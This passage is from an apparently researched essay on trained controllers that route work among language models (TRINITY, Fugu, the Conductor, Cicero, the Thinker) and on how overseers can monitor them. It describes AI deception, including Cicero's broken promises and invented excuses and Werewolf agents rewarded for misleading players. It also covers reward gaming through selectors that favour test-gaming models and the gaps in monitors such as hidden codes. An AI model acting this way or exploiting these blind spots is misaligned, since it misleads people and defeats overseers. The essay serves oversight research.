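For parameter $i$ in copy $k$, $\varepsilon_i^{(k)}$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The overall step size is $\sigma$, and $d_i$ gives each parameter its own scale. Each copy gets 16 complete runs, and its score is the share that end in a correct answer. The next version is a weighted average of the best copies:

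$$\theta^{\text{new}} = \sum_{r=1}^{\mu} w_r\, \theta^{[r]}.$$

Here $\theta^{[r]}$ is the copy that ranked $r$-th, the average covers the top $\mu$ copies, and the weights $w_r$ sum to 1. Each generation takes 512 runs, each with up to five calls to a large model, so the algorithm has to learn from few generations.

The main alternative was REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method. Each parameter has only a tiny influence on the final 0 or 1, so the gradient estimate is mostly noise. The evolutionary algorithm only has to rank whole copies. It also ignores most interactions between parameters, which Xu and colleagues argue does little harm here. As evidence, they cite a smaller matrix with only 1,024 weights, in which each of the ten scores depends on its own tenth of the hidden state. With this matrix, the system solved 55 percent of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark,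 compared with 61.5 percent for the full version.

The other columns below cover competition mathematics (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and general reasoning questions (RLPR). Scores are percentages.

| Training method | LiveCodeBench | MATH500 | MMLU | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 25.3 | 45.9 | 50.0 | 26.6 |
| Random search | 37.4 | 79.4 | 89.7 | 34.5 |
| Supervised learning | 59.2 | 78.6 | 90.6 | 36.0 |
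| sep-CMA-ES | 61.5 | 88.0 | 91.6 | 40.1 |

REINFORCE did so badly that the comparison provides little evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Its choices stayed close to uniform, and its RLPR score was below the 32 percent achieved by picking models at random. The simplest policy gradient method failed on this budget, but a stronger one with more data might succeed. The Werewolf agent described below is a selector trained successfully with reinforcement learning.

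Supervised learning came closest, but it needs labels that show which model is best in each situation. Labels for a single turn took 147,000 calls to language models. Xu and colleagues estimate that labels for five turns with roles would take about 87 billion calls.

In the single-turn labels for MMLU, each of the seven models counted as the best for 9 to 16 percent of questions, with ties broken at random. Several models must often have done equally well. A controller could therefore follow some unrelated pattern when choosing among them without losing reward, and benchmark scores would not reveal it.

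### What TRINITY gained

With every model limited to 4,096 output tokens per call, TRINITY averaged 70.4 percent over the four benchmarks. The average fell to 66.0 percent when GPT-5 handled every turn and the controller chose only the roles, and to 67.0 percent when the controller chose models without roles, so both kinds of choice contributed. After Xu and colleagues lifted the output limit, TRINITY solved 86.2 percent of recent LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 83.8 percent for GPT-5 alone.

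TRINITY's lead was smaller on unfamiliar benchmarks. It scored 50.0 percent on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 46.7 percent for the best single models, a gap of about one problem in thirty. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 76.8 percent, compared with 75.3 percent.

Xu and colleagues also tried a coordinator that works in words: they prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose the model and role at each turn. Its individual scores on the four original benchmarks average 53.8 percent, although the paper's text gives the average as 64.1. On either figure, the prompted frontier model did much worse than the trained controller, which adds fewer than 20,000 trained parameters to a small model. A developer who saw only this result would have a reason to prefer the trained controller, even though it is opaque.

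### Fugu, a product built on a selection head

Sakana AI, the company behind TRINITY, released Fugu in June 2026. Fugu looks like a single model to customers, but it passes each turn to one model in a pool that includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two changes from TRINITY, both meant to save time. Fugu has no roles, so its selection head produces only one score per model. The head can also read the hidden state at an early token, so the system can forward the request without generating any text itself.

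Training has two stages. In the supervised stage, Sakana AI ran every model in the pool several times on each question in a large collection with known answers. With $\bar r_{i,j}$ as the average reward of model $j$ on question $i$, the target probability for choosing that model is

$$p_i(j) = \frac{\exp(\bar r_{i,j}/\tau)}{\sum_{j'} \exp(\bar r_{i,j'}/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the target favours the best model. Suppose three models succeed on 90, 80 and 10 percent of attempts, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The targets are about 0.73, 0.27 and almost zero. Training moves the head's probabilities towards these targets, so the head learns that the second model is nearly as good as the first. A single "best model" label would not include this information.

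The second stage uses sep-CMA-ES on whole tasks. Sakana AI collected sessions from coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex, in which a model edits files, runs tools and reacts to errors over many turns. The reward is 1 if the task is complete at the end and 0 otherwise. This stage picks up differences between models that don't show up on single questions. For instance, some models plan well but are less reliable with tools.

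After the first stage, an auditor can compare the head's choices with a table of measured success rates. The second stage has no such table, because nobody knows which model was the right choice at turn 12 of a long session. Its final score of 0 or 1 also doesn't reflect how the task was passed. If one model in the pool passed more tests by writing code that recognised them, second-stage training would favour that model, even if nobody intended this.

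Fugu beat the best single model in its pool on 7 of 11 benchmarks. The table shows some of the results, along with scores for Fugu-Ultra, a slower variant that works differently.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Bench Pro (software repair) | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) | 59.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) | 80.2 | 82.1 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) | 87.8 | 90.8 |
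| GPQA Diamond (science) | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (many disciplines) | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) | 86.6 | 93.6 |

Most of the single-model scores come from the models' suppliers, who may have used different test software, so small gaps mean little. But the gap on SWE Bench Pro is large. Sending every task to Opus 4.8 would apparently have scored ten points higher than Fugu's own choices. A trained selector can therefore be quite wrong about which model to use, and the scores it assigns to the models come with no explanation that might help someone find the mistake.

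### What a log of Fugu's decisions would show

One Terminal Bench task required the system to fetch two bundles of code and merge them. Fugu gave the early turns to GPT-5.5. When the merge produced a conflict, Fugu switched to Opus 4.8, which resolved it. A complete log of that turn would contain:

- the transcript up to the conflict
- the hidden state, as a list of numbers
- the score for each model, and the model chosen
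- everything that Opus 4.8 then wrote and did

The log would not contain a reason for the switch. Sakana AI attributes it to Opus's skill at debugging, which is plausible, but people arrived at that interpretation afterwards. The same log would fit a controller that changes models whenever an error message appears or the transcript reaches a certain length. The log would also not show how GPT-5.5 would have handled the conflict, so nobody could tell from it whether the switch helped.

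The ambiguity grows when a controller has more than one objective. Sakana AI's September 2026 announcement, *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2*, presents two newer models that share a core architecture. Fugu Max is designed for the best output at the lowest cost, and Fugu Ultra v2 for the highest capability. If a log showed that a controller designed to limit cost had picked a cheap model, a reader could not tell whether it had treated the task as easy or had accepted a worse answer to save money.

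Customers see less than Sakana AI does, because model selection happens behind a single interface. The AI Leverage, a newsletter, warns users not to assume that they can audit every choice of model. However, customers can exclude particular models or providers from the pool, according to Sakana AI's product page, *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*. They can do this without understanding the controller.

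### The Conductor writes its instructions down

Sakana AI has also developed an orchestrator that communicates in words. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained the Conductor, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to plan how other models should tackle a problem. It writes some reasoning, then three lists: the subtasks in plain English, the model that gets each one, and which earlier answers that model may see. In one example, which involves counting certain stretches of an array, the Conductor tells one model to develop an efficient algorithm and another to implement it in Python, and lets the second model see the first one's answer.

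The training method is GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several plans for the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A plan earns 1 if it leads to a correct answer, 0.5 if it is well formed but leads to a wrong answer, and 0 if the software cannot read the lists. Training took 200 rounds on 960 problems.

The written instructions affect performance. Nielsen and colleagues trained a smaller version with 3 billion parameters, and it chose the same mix of models as the larger one. The larger version still performed better, which they attribute to better-worded instructions. A log of model choices alone would not have shown this difference.

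The Conductor writes instructions and still outscored TRINITY on the three unfamiliar benchmarks that the two papers share, averaging 61.9 percent to TRINITY's 54.2. The papers give the same scores for five of the seven individual models, which suggests that the test conditions were similar. The Conductor's language model is more than ten times as large as TRINITY's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using words. Still, together with the poor result for prompted Gemini, it suggests that training an orchestrator matters more than keeping it wordless.

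An overseer can rely on the instructions as a record of exactly what the other models received. The instructions also have to keep their ordinary meaning, because training leaves those models unchanged. The reasoning before the lists has no such safeguard, because the reward does not depend on its accuracy.

Fugu-Ultra uses the Conductor's approach. Sakana AI trained it with GRPO to write workflows of up to five steps, in which each model sees the others' work only if the workflow allows it. In one software-repair task, Opus 4.8 got stuck tracing a fault, and Fugu-Ultra then had GPT-5.5 examine the problem afresh. This resembles Fugu's switch at the merge conflict, but here the log would include the instruction that accompanied the switch. Although it shares Fugu's name, Fugu-Ultra is closer to HiPER, where a trained language model writes its own subgoals, than to a controller that computes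 only in numbers.

Fugu and TRINITY fit that description better, although both take a language model's hidden states as input. In TRINITY, a simple classifier could identify the type of task from those states without error. The controllers are opaque, but they depend on representations learned in language training, which researchers already have tools to study.

### A Werewolf player that chooses among drafts

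The closest match to the customer example is a system first published in 2023 and built on GPT-3.5. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), a different team from TRINITY's, trained a small policy to choose among a language model's proposals. In their version of Werewolf, two of the seven players are secretly werewolves, who kill one player each night. By day, everyone talks and votes to eliminate a suspect. One villager, the Seer, can check a player's identity each night, and another, the Doctor, can protect someone.

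At each decision, the language model sorts what it has heard into facts, likely truths and likely lies, and guesses every player's role. It then proposes three actions, which may be votes, night-time moves or whole speeches, with a written rationale for each. A separate network turns the situation and each proposal into vectors, here $e_s$ and $e_i$, each with $d$ components. A small attention network processes these vectors and picks proposal $i$ with probability

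$$\pi(i \mid s) = \frac{\exp(e_s \cdot e_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{3}\exp(e_s \cdot e_j/\sqrt{d})}.$$

The policy trains against earlier versions of itself and against language models with set playing styles. The reward is 100 points for a win and -100 for a loss, plus small rewards for events such as a successful kill. The language model's weights do not change.

Xu and colleagues wanted the policy to correct habits that reasoning did not fix. They asked GPT-4 to play rock-paper-scissors 100 times. It correctly reasoned each time that it should choose at random, but it still played rock too often. A reader could not have predicted this pattern from the reasoning.

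The trained policy changed the choices considerably:

- On the first night, a werewolf has no information and should pick a victim at random. The language model alone strongly favoured Player 0, while the trained policy chose almost uniformly.
- The Doctor's best first move is self-protection. The language model did this 62 percent of the time, and the policy did it 94 percent of the time.
- When two players both claimed to be the Seer, the language model as a villager abstained from voting 69 percent of the time, although one of the two had to be a werewolf. The policy abstained much less often and learned to vote for the impostor.

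In games with six human players, the full agent won 52 percent of games overall, the same as a human in that seat. An agent that used only the language model won 42 percent. These figures have standard errors of 6 to 8 points, so the match with human players is approximate. A cleaner test kept the three proposals but let the language model choose among them. Against the full agents, this version won 23 percent of games as a villager and 61 percent as a werewolf, compared with 30 and 70 percent when the policy chose.

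The policy also worked with other language models without further training. It raised GPT-4's win rate from 23 to 35 percent and that of ChatGLM-6B, a much weaker model, from 11 to 21 percent. This supports the idea that the goal-directed part of such a system can be in the controller.

When playing a werewolf, the language model sometimes revealed its role by mistake because it had just been reasoning as a werewolf. These slips became much rarer once the system generated several drafts and the policy chose among them. The reward for winning evidently taught the policy to avoid drafts that revealed the role. An overseer who read only the final speeches would therefore see fewer slips than the language model had produced, and would have to read the rejected drafts to find the rest.

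As in the customer example, a small policy in the Werewolf system picks from finished texts, each with a rationale that does not explain why the policy picked it. But the Werewolf policy reads vectors that a language network made from the proposals and their rationales, so the written reasons can affect its choice. The Werewolf language model is also told its role and the aim of the game. It may write that it plans to frame an innocent player, so a monitor could spot the deception without looking at the policy. The customer-service model is told nothing about retention, so its text would not reveal that aim.

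Xu and colleagues also built a version with a more readable interface. Its policy chose from 13 fixed instructions, such as "claim to be the Seer", and the language model then wrote a matching speech. Playing as a villager against the full agents, this version won 27 percent of games, compared with 30 percent for the version that chose freely among drafts, a difference within the margin of error. The fixed instructions were too coarse for some situations, such as deciding whether to defend an accused teammate. However, the log recorded each move the policy chose by name, rather than as the number of one of three drafts.

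## Controllers that give a speaking model its intentions

Two other systems give the language model much more detailed instructions than the 13 fixed ones in the Werewolf agent. Cicero, which Meta released in 2022, plans moves in the board game Diplomacy and writes messages to match. The Thinker, which Tencent AI Lab described in 2024, decides what to claim about each player in nine-player Werewolf. In both systems, the controller passes the language model a structured intent, which an overseer can compare with the text and with what the system does next. A log of which model or draft the controller chose does not allow this comparison.

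### How Cicero gets from a plan to a message

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn they negotiate in private, two at a time, and then all their orders take effect at once. Players need allies but cannot rely on them, because agreements are not binding.

Cicero first predicts each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far, using an imitation model trained on human games. On its own, such a model is easy to exploit. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) gives the example of an opponent who writes that they are glad Cicero agreed to leave Paris. Human players mostly write this after a real agreement, so an imitator might leave Paris even when that is a blunder.

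A planning algorithm, piKL, then corrects the predictions. It assumes that players want to score well but also behave roughly as people do. For each player $i$, it looks for the policy $\pi_i$ that maximises

$$U_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected score when the others follow $\pi_{-i}$, and $\tau_i$ is the imitation model's prediction. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi_i$ departs from that prediction. In each round, the algorithm gives action $a$ a probability proportional to $\tau_i(a)\exp(Q_i(a)/\lambda)$, where $Q_i(a)$ is the action's expected score. It then averages these probabilities over the rounds.

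Suppose the imitation model gives England an 80 percent chance of retreating and a 20 percent chance of attacking, with expected scores of 0.15 and 0.20 respectively. The predicted chance of an attack rises to only 22 percent if $\lambda$ is 0.5, but to 40 percent if $\lambda$ is 0.05 and 97 percent if $\lambda$ is 0.01.

Cicero chooses its own move by a similar rule:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \big[u_i(a, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a)\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.003.$$

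This $\lambda$ is smaller than the values Cicero uses to predict other players, so Cicero's conversations affect its predictions of them more than its own actions.

The expected scores come from a network that Meta trained by reinforcement learning, in games that Cicero's planner played against itself. Those games contained no messages, because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. The language model learned only by imitating people. The goal of winning is therefore in the planner, as it would be with a frozen executor. Cicero is still a mixed case, since its planner is a search algorithm built around learned networks, and engineers can inspect the predictions and scores at each stage more easily than a recurrent memory vector.

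Next, Cicero sets the intent for a message to a particular player. The intent combines the move Cicero currently plans to make with a move it would like the recipient to make. To choose the recipient's move, according to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), Cicero considers moves that the recipient might plausibly make and that a person might plausibly propose, then picks the one that would be best for Cicero.

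A language model with 2.7 billion parameters then writes the message. It was trained on almost 13 million messages from human games, but the players hadn't recorded their intentions, so Meta had to infer them. Another model took each conversation up to a given message and predicted the moves that the message implied, as if both sides had then confirmed them. Meta trained this labelling model without the 5 percent of turns that looked most dishonest, judged by how likely someone was to complain of a lie on the next turn. If a person who planned to attack Belgium wrote that they would leave it alone, the label would usually show no attack. The language model's training data therefore contained few denials paired with hostile plans, and it learned to write messages that match their intents.

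Expert players judged 93 percent of its unfiltered messages consistent with the plan. Without intents, the figure was 83 percent.

### What the filters remove

Cicero generates several drafts and discards those that fail a series of checks. An ensemble of 16 classifiers screens for nonsense. Another filter checks each draft against the intent. It uses an action-prediction model to estimate the probability of Cicero's planned move with and without the draft in the conversation, and rejects the draft if including it lowers that probability by more than half a percentage point. Brown and colleagues calibrated this filter on 1,013 messages, of which 20 contradicted their intents. It rejected 65 percent of the contradictory messages, though 20 cases are too few for a precise estimate, and 24 percent of the others.

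A value filter predicts how the recipient would respond to each of eight draft messages, then calculates Cicero's expected score if Cicero makes its planned move. When the scores differ enough, which happens about 15 percent of the time, the filter discards the three drafts with the lowest scores.

Together, the two filters tend to keep Cicero from mentioning its hostile plans. Suppose Cicero plans to attack England. A draft that announces the attack would let England defend itself, so the value filter tends to reject it. A draft that denies the attack makes the planned move look less likely, so the intent filter tends to reject it too. A draft about something else can pass both, so Cicero can withhold its plan without writing anything false. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a forum commentary, also concludes that Cicero can withhold information.

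Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who did not know they were playing a machine. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than one game. Each negotiation lasted five minutes, and *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* suggests that the time pressure helped Cicero's mistakes go unnoticed.

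### A promise that outlasts the plan

Cicero recalculates its intents whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest ones. A promise can therefore match the plan when Cicero sends it and still be false by the time the orders take effect.

In one position from the paper, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. When England accepts, Cicero predicts with 85 percent confidence that England will leave the English Channel, and plans to withdraw its own fleet to the North Atlantic. The rest of this example is invented. Cicero tells England that the French fleet is leaving, which is what it would order if the turn ended now. Germany then tells Cicero that it is about to attack England, which would leave Edinburgh poorly defended.

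Suppose that, given the conversation, the imitation model puts the probability of withdrawing at 0.90 and of attacking Edinburgh at 0.05. For simplicity, let these stay the same after Germany's message. The planner's totals are then:

| | Withdraw | Attack Edinburgh |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score before Germany writes | 0.200 | 0.194 |
| Total, including $0.003 \log \tau$ | 0.1997 | 0.1850 |
| Expected score after Germany writes | 0.203 | 0.215 |
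| Total, including $0.003 \log \tau$ | 0.2027 | 0.2060 |

With these numbers, Cicero attacks, because it would break the promise to England for any gain in expected score above 0.0087, or about 6 percent of what an average player scores in a game. The planner also models only how messages affect moves in the current turn, so it leaves out the resulting loss of trust.

England receives no warning. A trained scheduler decides when to write to each player based on the conversation and the board, without access to the intents. If it prompted another message to England, the value filter would tend to reject a draft that revealed the attack.

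No single component clearly deceived England. The language model described the plan accurately. The planner produced no messages and treated the promise as a small adjustment to the score of one move. The intent filter passed the message, which matched the plan. The value filter comes closest to targeting the recipient's beliefs, but the message could have gone out without it. Still, England formed a false belief that benefited Cicero, and the same would happen in any game where the calculations gave the same results. If this is deception, it results from how the components interact, because Cicero revises its plans after making promises but has no step for telling the other player.

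A monitor that checked each message against the intent behind it would find nothing wrong here. To catch the problem, it would have to record earlier promises and compare them with Cicero's final orders.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Meta's paper describes Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talks to. Mike Lewis, one of its creators, wrote that it was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that it sometimes changes its mind. In a public Q&A, the research team's account, MetaAI_Official, added that the best players rarely lie because lying destroys trust. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* reported that Cicero's creators had removed its ability to lie. That is an overstatement, since the paper acknowledges that some messages contradicted Cicero's plans.

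Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, searched Cicero's game transcripts and called it "an expert liar". In their main example, Cicero, playing France, first agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised to support England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they could attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain this case, because the plan with Germany came before the promise to England.

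The order of events is strong evidence against a single change of plan, but at least three explanations remain. The plan could have changed twice, from attacking England to defending it and back again, as messages arrived from each side. Or the intent may not have covered the promise. Cicero's intents list moves and cannot express "if anyone invades, I will help", so the filter may have had nothing to compare the promise with. Or the message may have contradicted the intent and still passed the filter, as about a third of the contradictions did in Meta's test. Only the first explanation fits Meta's account that messages match current plans. A record of the intent behind each message could help show which explanation is right, but the transcripts contain only the messages and the moves.

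In a clearer example from Park and colleagues, Cicero went offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. They attribute this reply to the goal of winning by gaining trust. Imitation is a simpler explanation. Brown and colleagues found that the language model often invented details about its personal life because people chat about such things in the training data, and they blocked roughly 100 words and phrases to reduce this. Cicero's plans consisted only of game moves, so they could not have specified this reply. The falsehood probably came from the executor, whereas the broken promise in the Edinburgh example came from the controller.

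The two sides also use different standards. Meta compares each message with Cicero's plan at the time it sent the message. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and their definition does not require a system to have beliefs or goals. Under that definition, the Edinburgh exchange would count as deception if it were part of a regular pattern. Their standard is more useful for oversight because it covers harm that arises between components even when each one works as designed. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) apply a similar principle to research policy in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*. They propose basing safeguards on what a deceptive mechanism could do, whatever its developers intended.

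### What 24 more games showed

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how often Cicero broke its word. They used 24 games between Cicero and people, who spent more than 200 hours playing in total. Unlike the league's players, these participants knew that some of their opponents were machines. Cicero won 20 of the games.

The researchers trained a parser to turn messages into formal descriptions of promised moves, then compared these with the orders players submitted. They counted a promise as broken even if the player had honestly changed plans without telling anyone, so the Edinburgh exchange would count.

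| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Cicero broke commitments about half as often per message as humans did, but it sent about twice as many messages. Each Cicero therefore broke almost as many commitments per game as each human, about 1.3 compared with 1.4.

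The detector was also unreliable. Only 51 percent of the cases it flagged were real, and it found 71 percent of the real ones. It could not detect a broken alliance unless someone had promised a particular move, so it would miss some of the conduct that Park and colleagues describe. The numbers make it unlikely that Cicero broke promises about specific moves much more often than human players do, but they do not show that Park and colleagues misread the North Sea case.

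Players marked 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people. But they were poor at detecting lies, and recipients spotted only five of the 45 messages to other humans that the senders had labelled as lies. People told Cicero 273 deliberate lies, more than they told each other, perhaps because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

Talking may have contributed little to Cicero's victories. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the researchers let three of the seven players send messages and varied what those messages could contain. The best version added about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that count towards winning (95 percent interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing as France instead of Russia, the middle-ranking power, added 2.8 centres. Jonathan May, a co-author, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero's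 talk is "not reflective of what it's actually doing". That is hard to reconcile with the 93 percent consistency in Meta's expert ratings, although messages can be consistent with a plan and still reveal little of it. If the planner wins mainly through its moves, an overseer who reads only the messages will miss most of how it pursues its goal.

### The Thinker

Moves are a natural way to express intents in Diplomacy, but most of Werewolf consists of claims about players' roles. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*, therefore built an interface that carries such claims. Their version of the game has three werewolves, three ordinary villagers, a Seer, a Witch who can save or poison players, and a Hunter who can shoot someone when eliminated. They recorded 18,800 human games, with about 6,000 hours of speech.

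The system has three parts. The Listener, a language model, summarises each speech and converts it into a table of numbers,

$$\mathbf{F} \in \mathbb{Z}^{N \times M},$$

with a row for each of the $N$ players and a column for each of $M$ attributes, such as role or planned vote. Suppose Player 3 says, "I am the Seer. I checked Player 9, who is good, and I suspect Player 8." The table then marks Player 3 as a claimed Seer, Player 9 as checked and good, and Player 8 as a possible werewolf. The Listener records what the speaker claimed without judging whether it is true.

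The Thinker is a network of a few small layers that reads these tables and the state of the game. It chooses actions such as votes and produces a speech instruction in the same format as the Listener's table. The Presenter, another language model, turns the instruction into a speech.

The Thinker's training loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BC}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{id}}.$$

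The first, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BC}} = -\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)]$, rewards the Thinker for doing what human players did. The second is the reinforcement learning loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\theta'}(a \mid s)}\, A(s,a)\right],$$

where $\theta'$ are the parameters before the update and the advantage $A$ measures how much better an action did than expected. The third term trains an extra output that predicts every player's role. Wu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 and lowered $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 during training. When $\alpha$ fell to zero, werewolves stopped claiming to be the Seer, a common human tactic that is hard to learn by trial and error. The imitation term thus keeps the Thinker close to human play, much as the imitation model does for Cicero.

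Unlike Cicero's reward, the Thinker's directly encourages deception. Werewolves receive 4 points for winning and additional reward for making players on the opposing Good side more likely to mistake them for another role. Being mistaken for the Seer earns four times as much reward as being mistaken for a villager. Separate networks play the two sides, so werewolves train against the role predictions of the Good side's Thinker.

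Neither language model takes part in this training. To save time, Wu and colleagues fed the Thinker's speech instructions back into the game as if they were the Listener's tables. The game's reward therefore never reaches the language models, and the numbers in an instruction keep the meanings the designers gave them.

The Presenter does not always follow its instructions, so the Listener reads the finished speech and produces a new table, which the system compares with the original instruction. Claims about the speaker must match exactly, and claims about others must be consistent with the instruction. If the speech fails, the Presenter tries again, and after too many failures the system uses a speech based on fixed rules. The filter can still miss invented details, because statements on matters the instruction did not mention can pass.

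### What the Thinker gained

Wu and colleagues ran about 600 games that mixed five systems. In another test, with the filter off, experienced players checked speeches for obvious errors, such as a werewolf admitting its role.

| System | Games won | Werewolf speeches without obvious errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| GPT-3.5 with the Thinker | 45.0% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4 alone | 42.5% | 66.7% |
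| GPT-4 with the Thinker | 46.3% | 96.2% |
| Fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter model with the Thinker | 45.9% | 96.2% |

With the Thinker in control, a small language model did about as well as GPT-4, so the controller supplied much of the strategic skill. The choice of language model still affected reliability, because GPT-3.5 revealed its role in most of its speeches as a werewolf, even when it had instructions.

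In another comparison, the Thinker with GPT-4 won 53.5 percent of games. A variant modelled on the draft-choosing Werewolf agent, in which the controller picked one of three instructions written by GPT-4, won 47.8 percent. A variant modelled on Cicero, with a single planned action as its intent, won 34.4 percent. Wu and colleagues built both variants and had to train the draft-choosing one on recorded games, so the comparison may favour their own design. The result still suggests that an interface with more readable content can also improve performance.

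### The role predictions

The extra output gives the Thinker's best guess at each player's role. Wu and colleagues added it to reveal the Thinker's deductions, which may differ from the instructions it sends the Presenter. They tested it on 300 human games, from the point of view of ordinary villagers. The Thinker identified the special roles more accurately than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and its accuracy improved over the course of a game, while theirs mostly declined.

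Suppose Player 3 is a werewolf and accuses Player 8, who is really the Seer. The speech alone cannot show whether Player 3 is lying or mistaken. With a log of the role predictions and the speech instructions, an overseer could tell several cases apart:

| Role prediction for Player 8 | Instruction | Speech | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seer | Call Player 8 a werewolf | "Player 8 is a werewolf" | The controller chose a false claim |
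| Werewolf | Call Player 8 a werewolf | "Player 8 is a werewolf" | The controller made a mistake |
| Seer | Call Player 8 the Seer | "Player 8 is a werewolf" | The executor ignored its instruction |

Cicero's intents would not distinguish the first two cases, because they show its plans but not its conclusions about the other players. The Thinker's role predictions could show that it had identified Player 8 as the Seer, but they would not explain why it accused that player instead of staying quiet.

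The third term of the loss trains the Thinker to make these predictions accurate by comparing them with the true roles, and a werewolf gains nothing by making its own predictions wrong. This is an advantage over a written explanation that nobody checks against the facts.

However, an accurate prediction does not prove that the Thinker used it. The predictions, actions and instructions all come from the same shared layers, but the loss does not require them to agree. The Thinker might accuse Player 8 because accusations at that point in a game tend to succeed, and might have done so even if it had predicted that Player 8 was a villager. Researchers could test this by altering the evidence about Player 8's role and checking whether the instruction changes along with the prediction.

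Another problem is that werewolves earn reward for shifting the Good side's predictions, and a trick that works on these predictions may not work on people. Wu and colleagues saw signs of this when 13 people joined games against the system. Werewolves that convinced other AI players often looked suspicious to humans, for instance because they all voted for the same person.

The method also needs correct answers to train on. In Werewolf, the game records each player's true role. In the customer example, the firm could train its controller to predict whether a customer had understood the price rise, but it would first have to find out by asking a sample of customers.

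Wu and colleagues propose a live log of the Thinker's predictions and instructions to guard against misuse, but acknowledge that the reasoning behind them may still be hard to interpret. They also suggest replacing the table of claims with hidden vectors, which would transfer more easily to other tasks but would be harder to read and control. The interface would then resemble the wordless codes of internal reinforcement learning, and an overseer would lose the middle column of the table above.

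### Later Werewolf agents plan in words

Recent work on Werewolf has often moved in the other direction. *Beyond What to Say* (Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2026) lists many agents from 2024 and 2025 that rely on prompts, hand-written rules or explicit game strategies. One 2025 system, Time to Talk, uses one component to decide whether to speak and another to write the message, but the first passes on only a decision about timing, with no plan for what to say.

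In Tanaka and colleagues' own agent, a language model writes short private thoughts about what the agent might say next, such as a plan to pose as the Seer to protect a werewolf. The model scores each thought from 1 to 5 for how strongly the agent should express it. When no particular player is due to speak, the agent speaks if the highest-scoring thought it is considering scores at least 4.0. When another player is due to reply, the agent interrupts only if that score is at least 4.3. The selected thought then guides the wording of the message.

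These thoughts serve the same purpose as the Thinker's speech instructions, and a monitor could read them without having to decode numbers. But the agent has no separate output trained on the true roles. If it privately wrote that Player 8 was a werewolf, the model's own text would be an overseer's only evidence that it believed this.

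## What inspecting the chain of thought can show

According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, developers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and reasoning text. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Because of how transformers are designed, overseers have good reason to expect a language model's longer reasoning to appear in its text, but that reason does not apply to a controller with its own memory.

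### Why a transformer has to write down long reasoning

At each token, a transformer's layers run in order from bottom to top, and each layer can also use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. Information can therefore move up through the layers or forward to later tokens, but it can return from a higher layer to a lower one only through the token the model writes at the end of each pass, which enters at the bottom layer for the next pass.

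Suppose a problem takes 500 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and a model can do at most 50 of them in one pass through its layers. The model needs at least ten passes, and it has to carry intermediate results from one pass to the next at least nine times, using tokens that a monitor can read.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in this kind of monitoring and warns that the opportunity may be fragile. The argument also depends on the tokens keeping their ordinary meaning. That is plausible because language models first learn to predict human writing, although a transformer could in theory hide a private code in normal-looking text.

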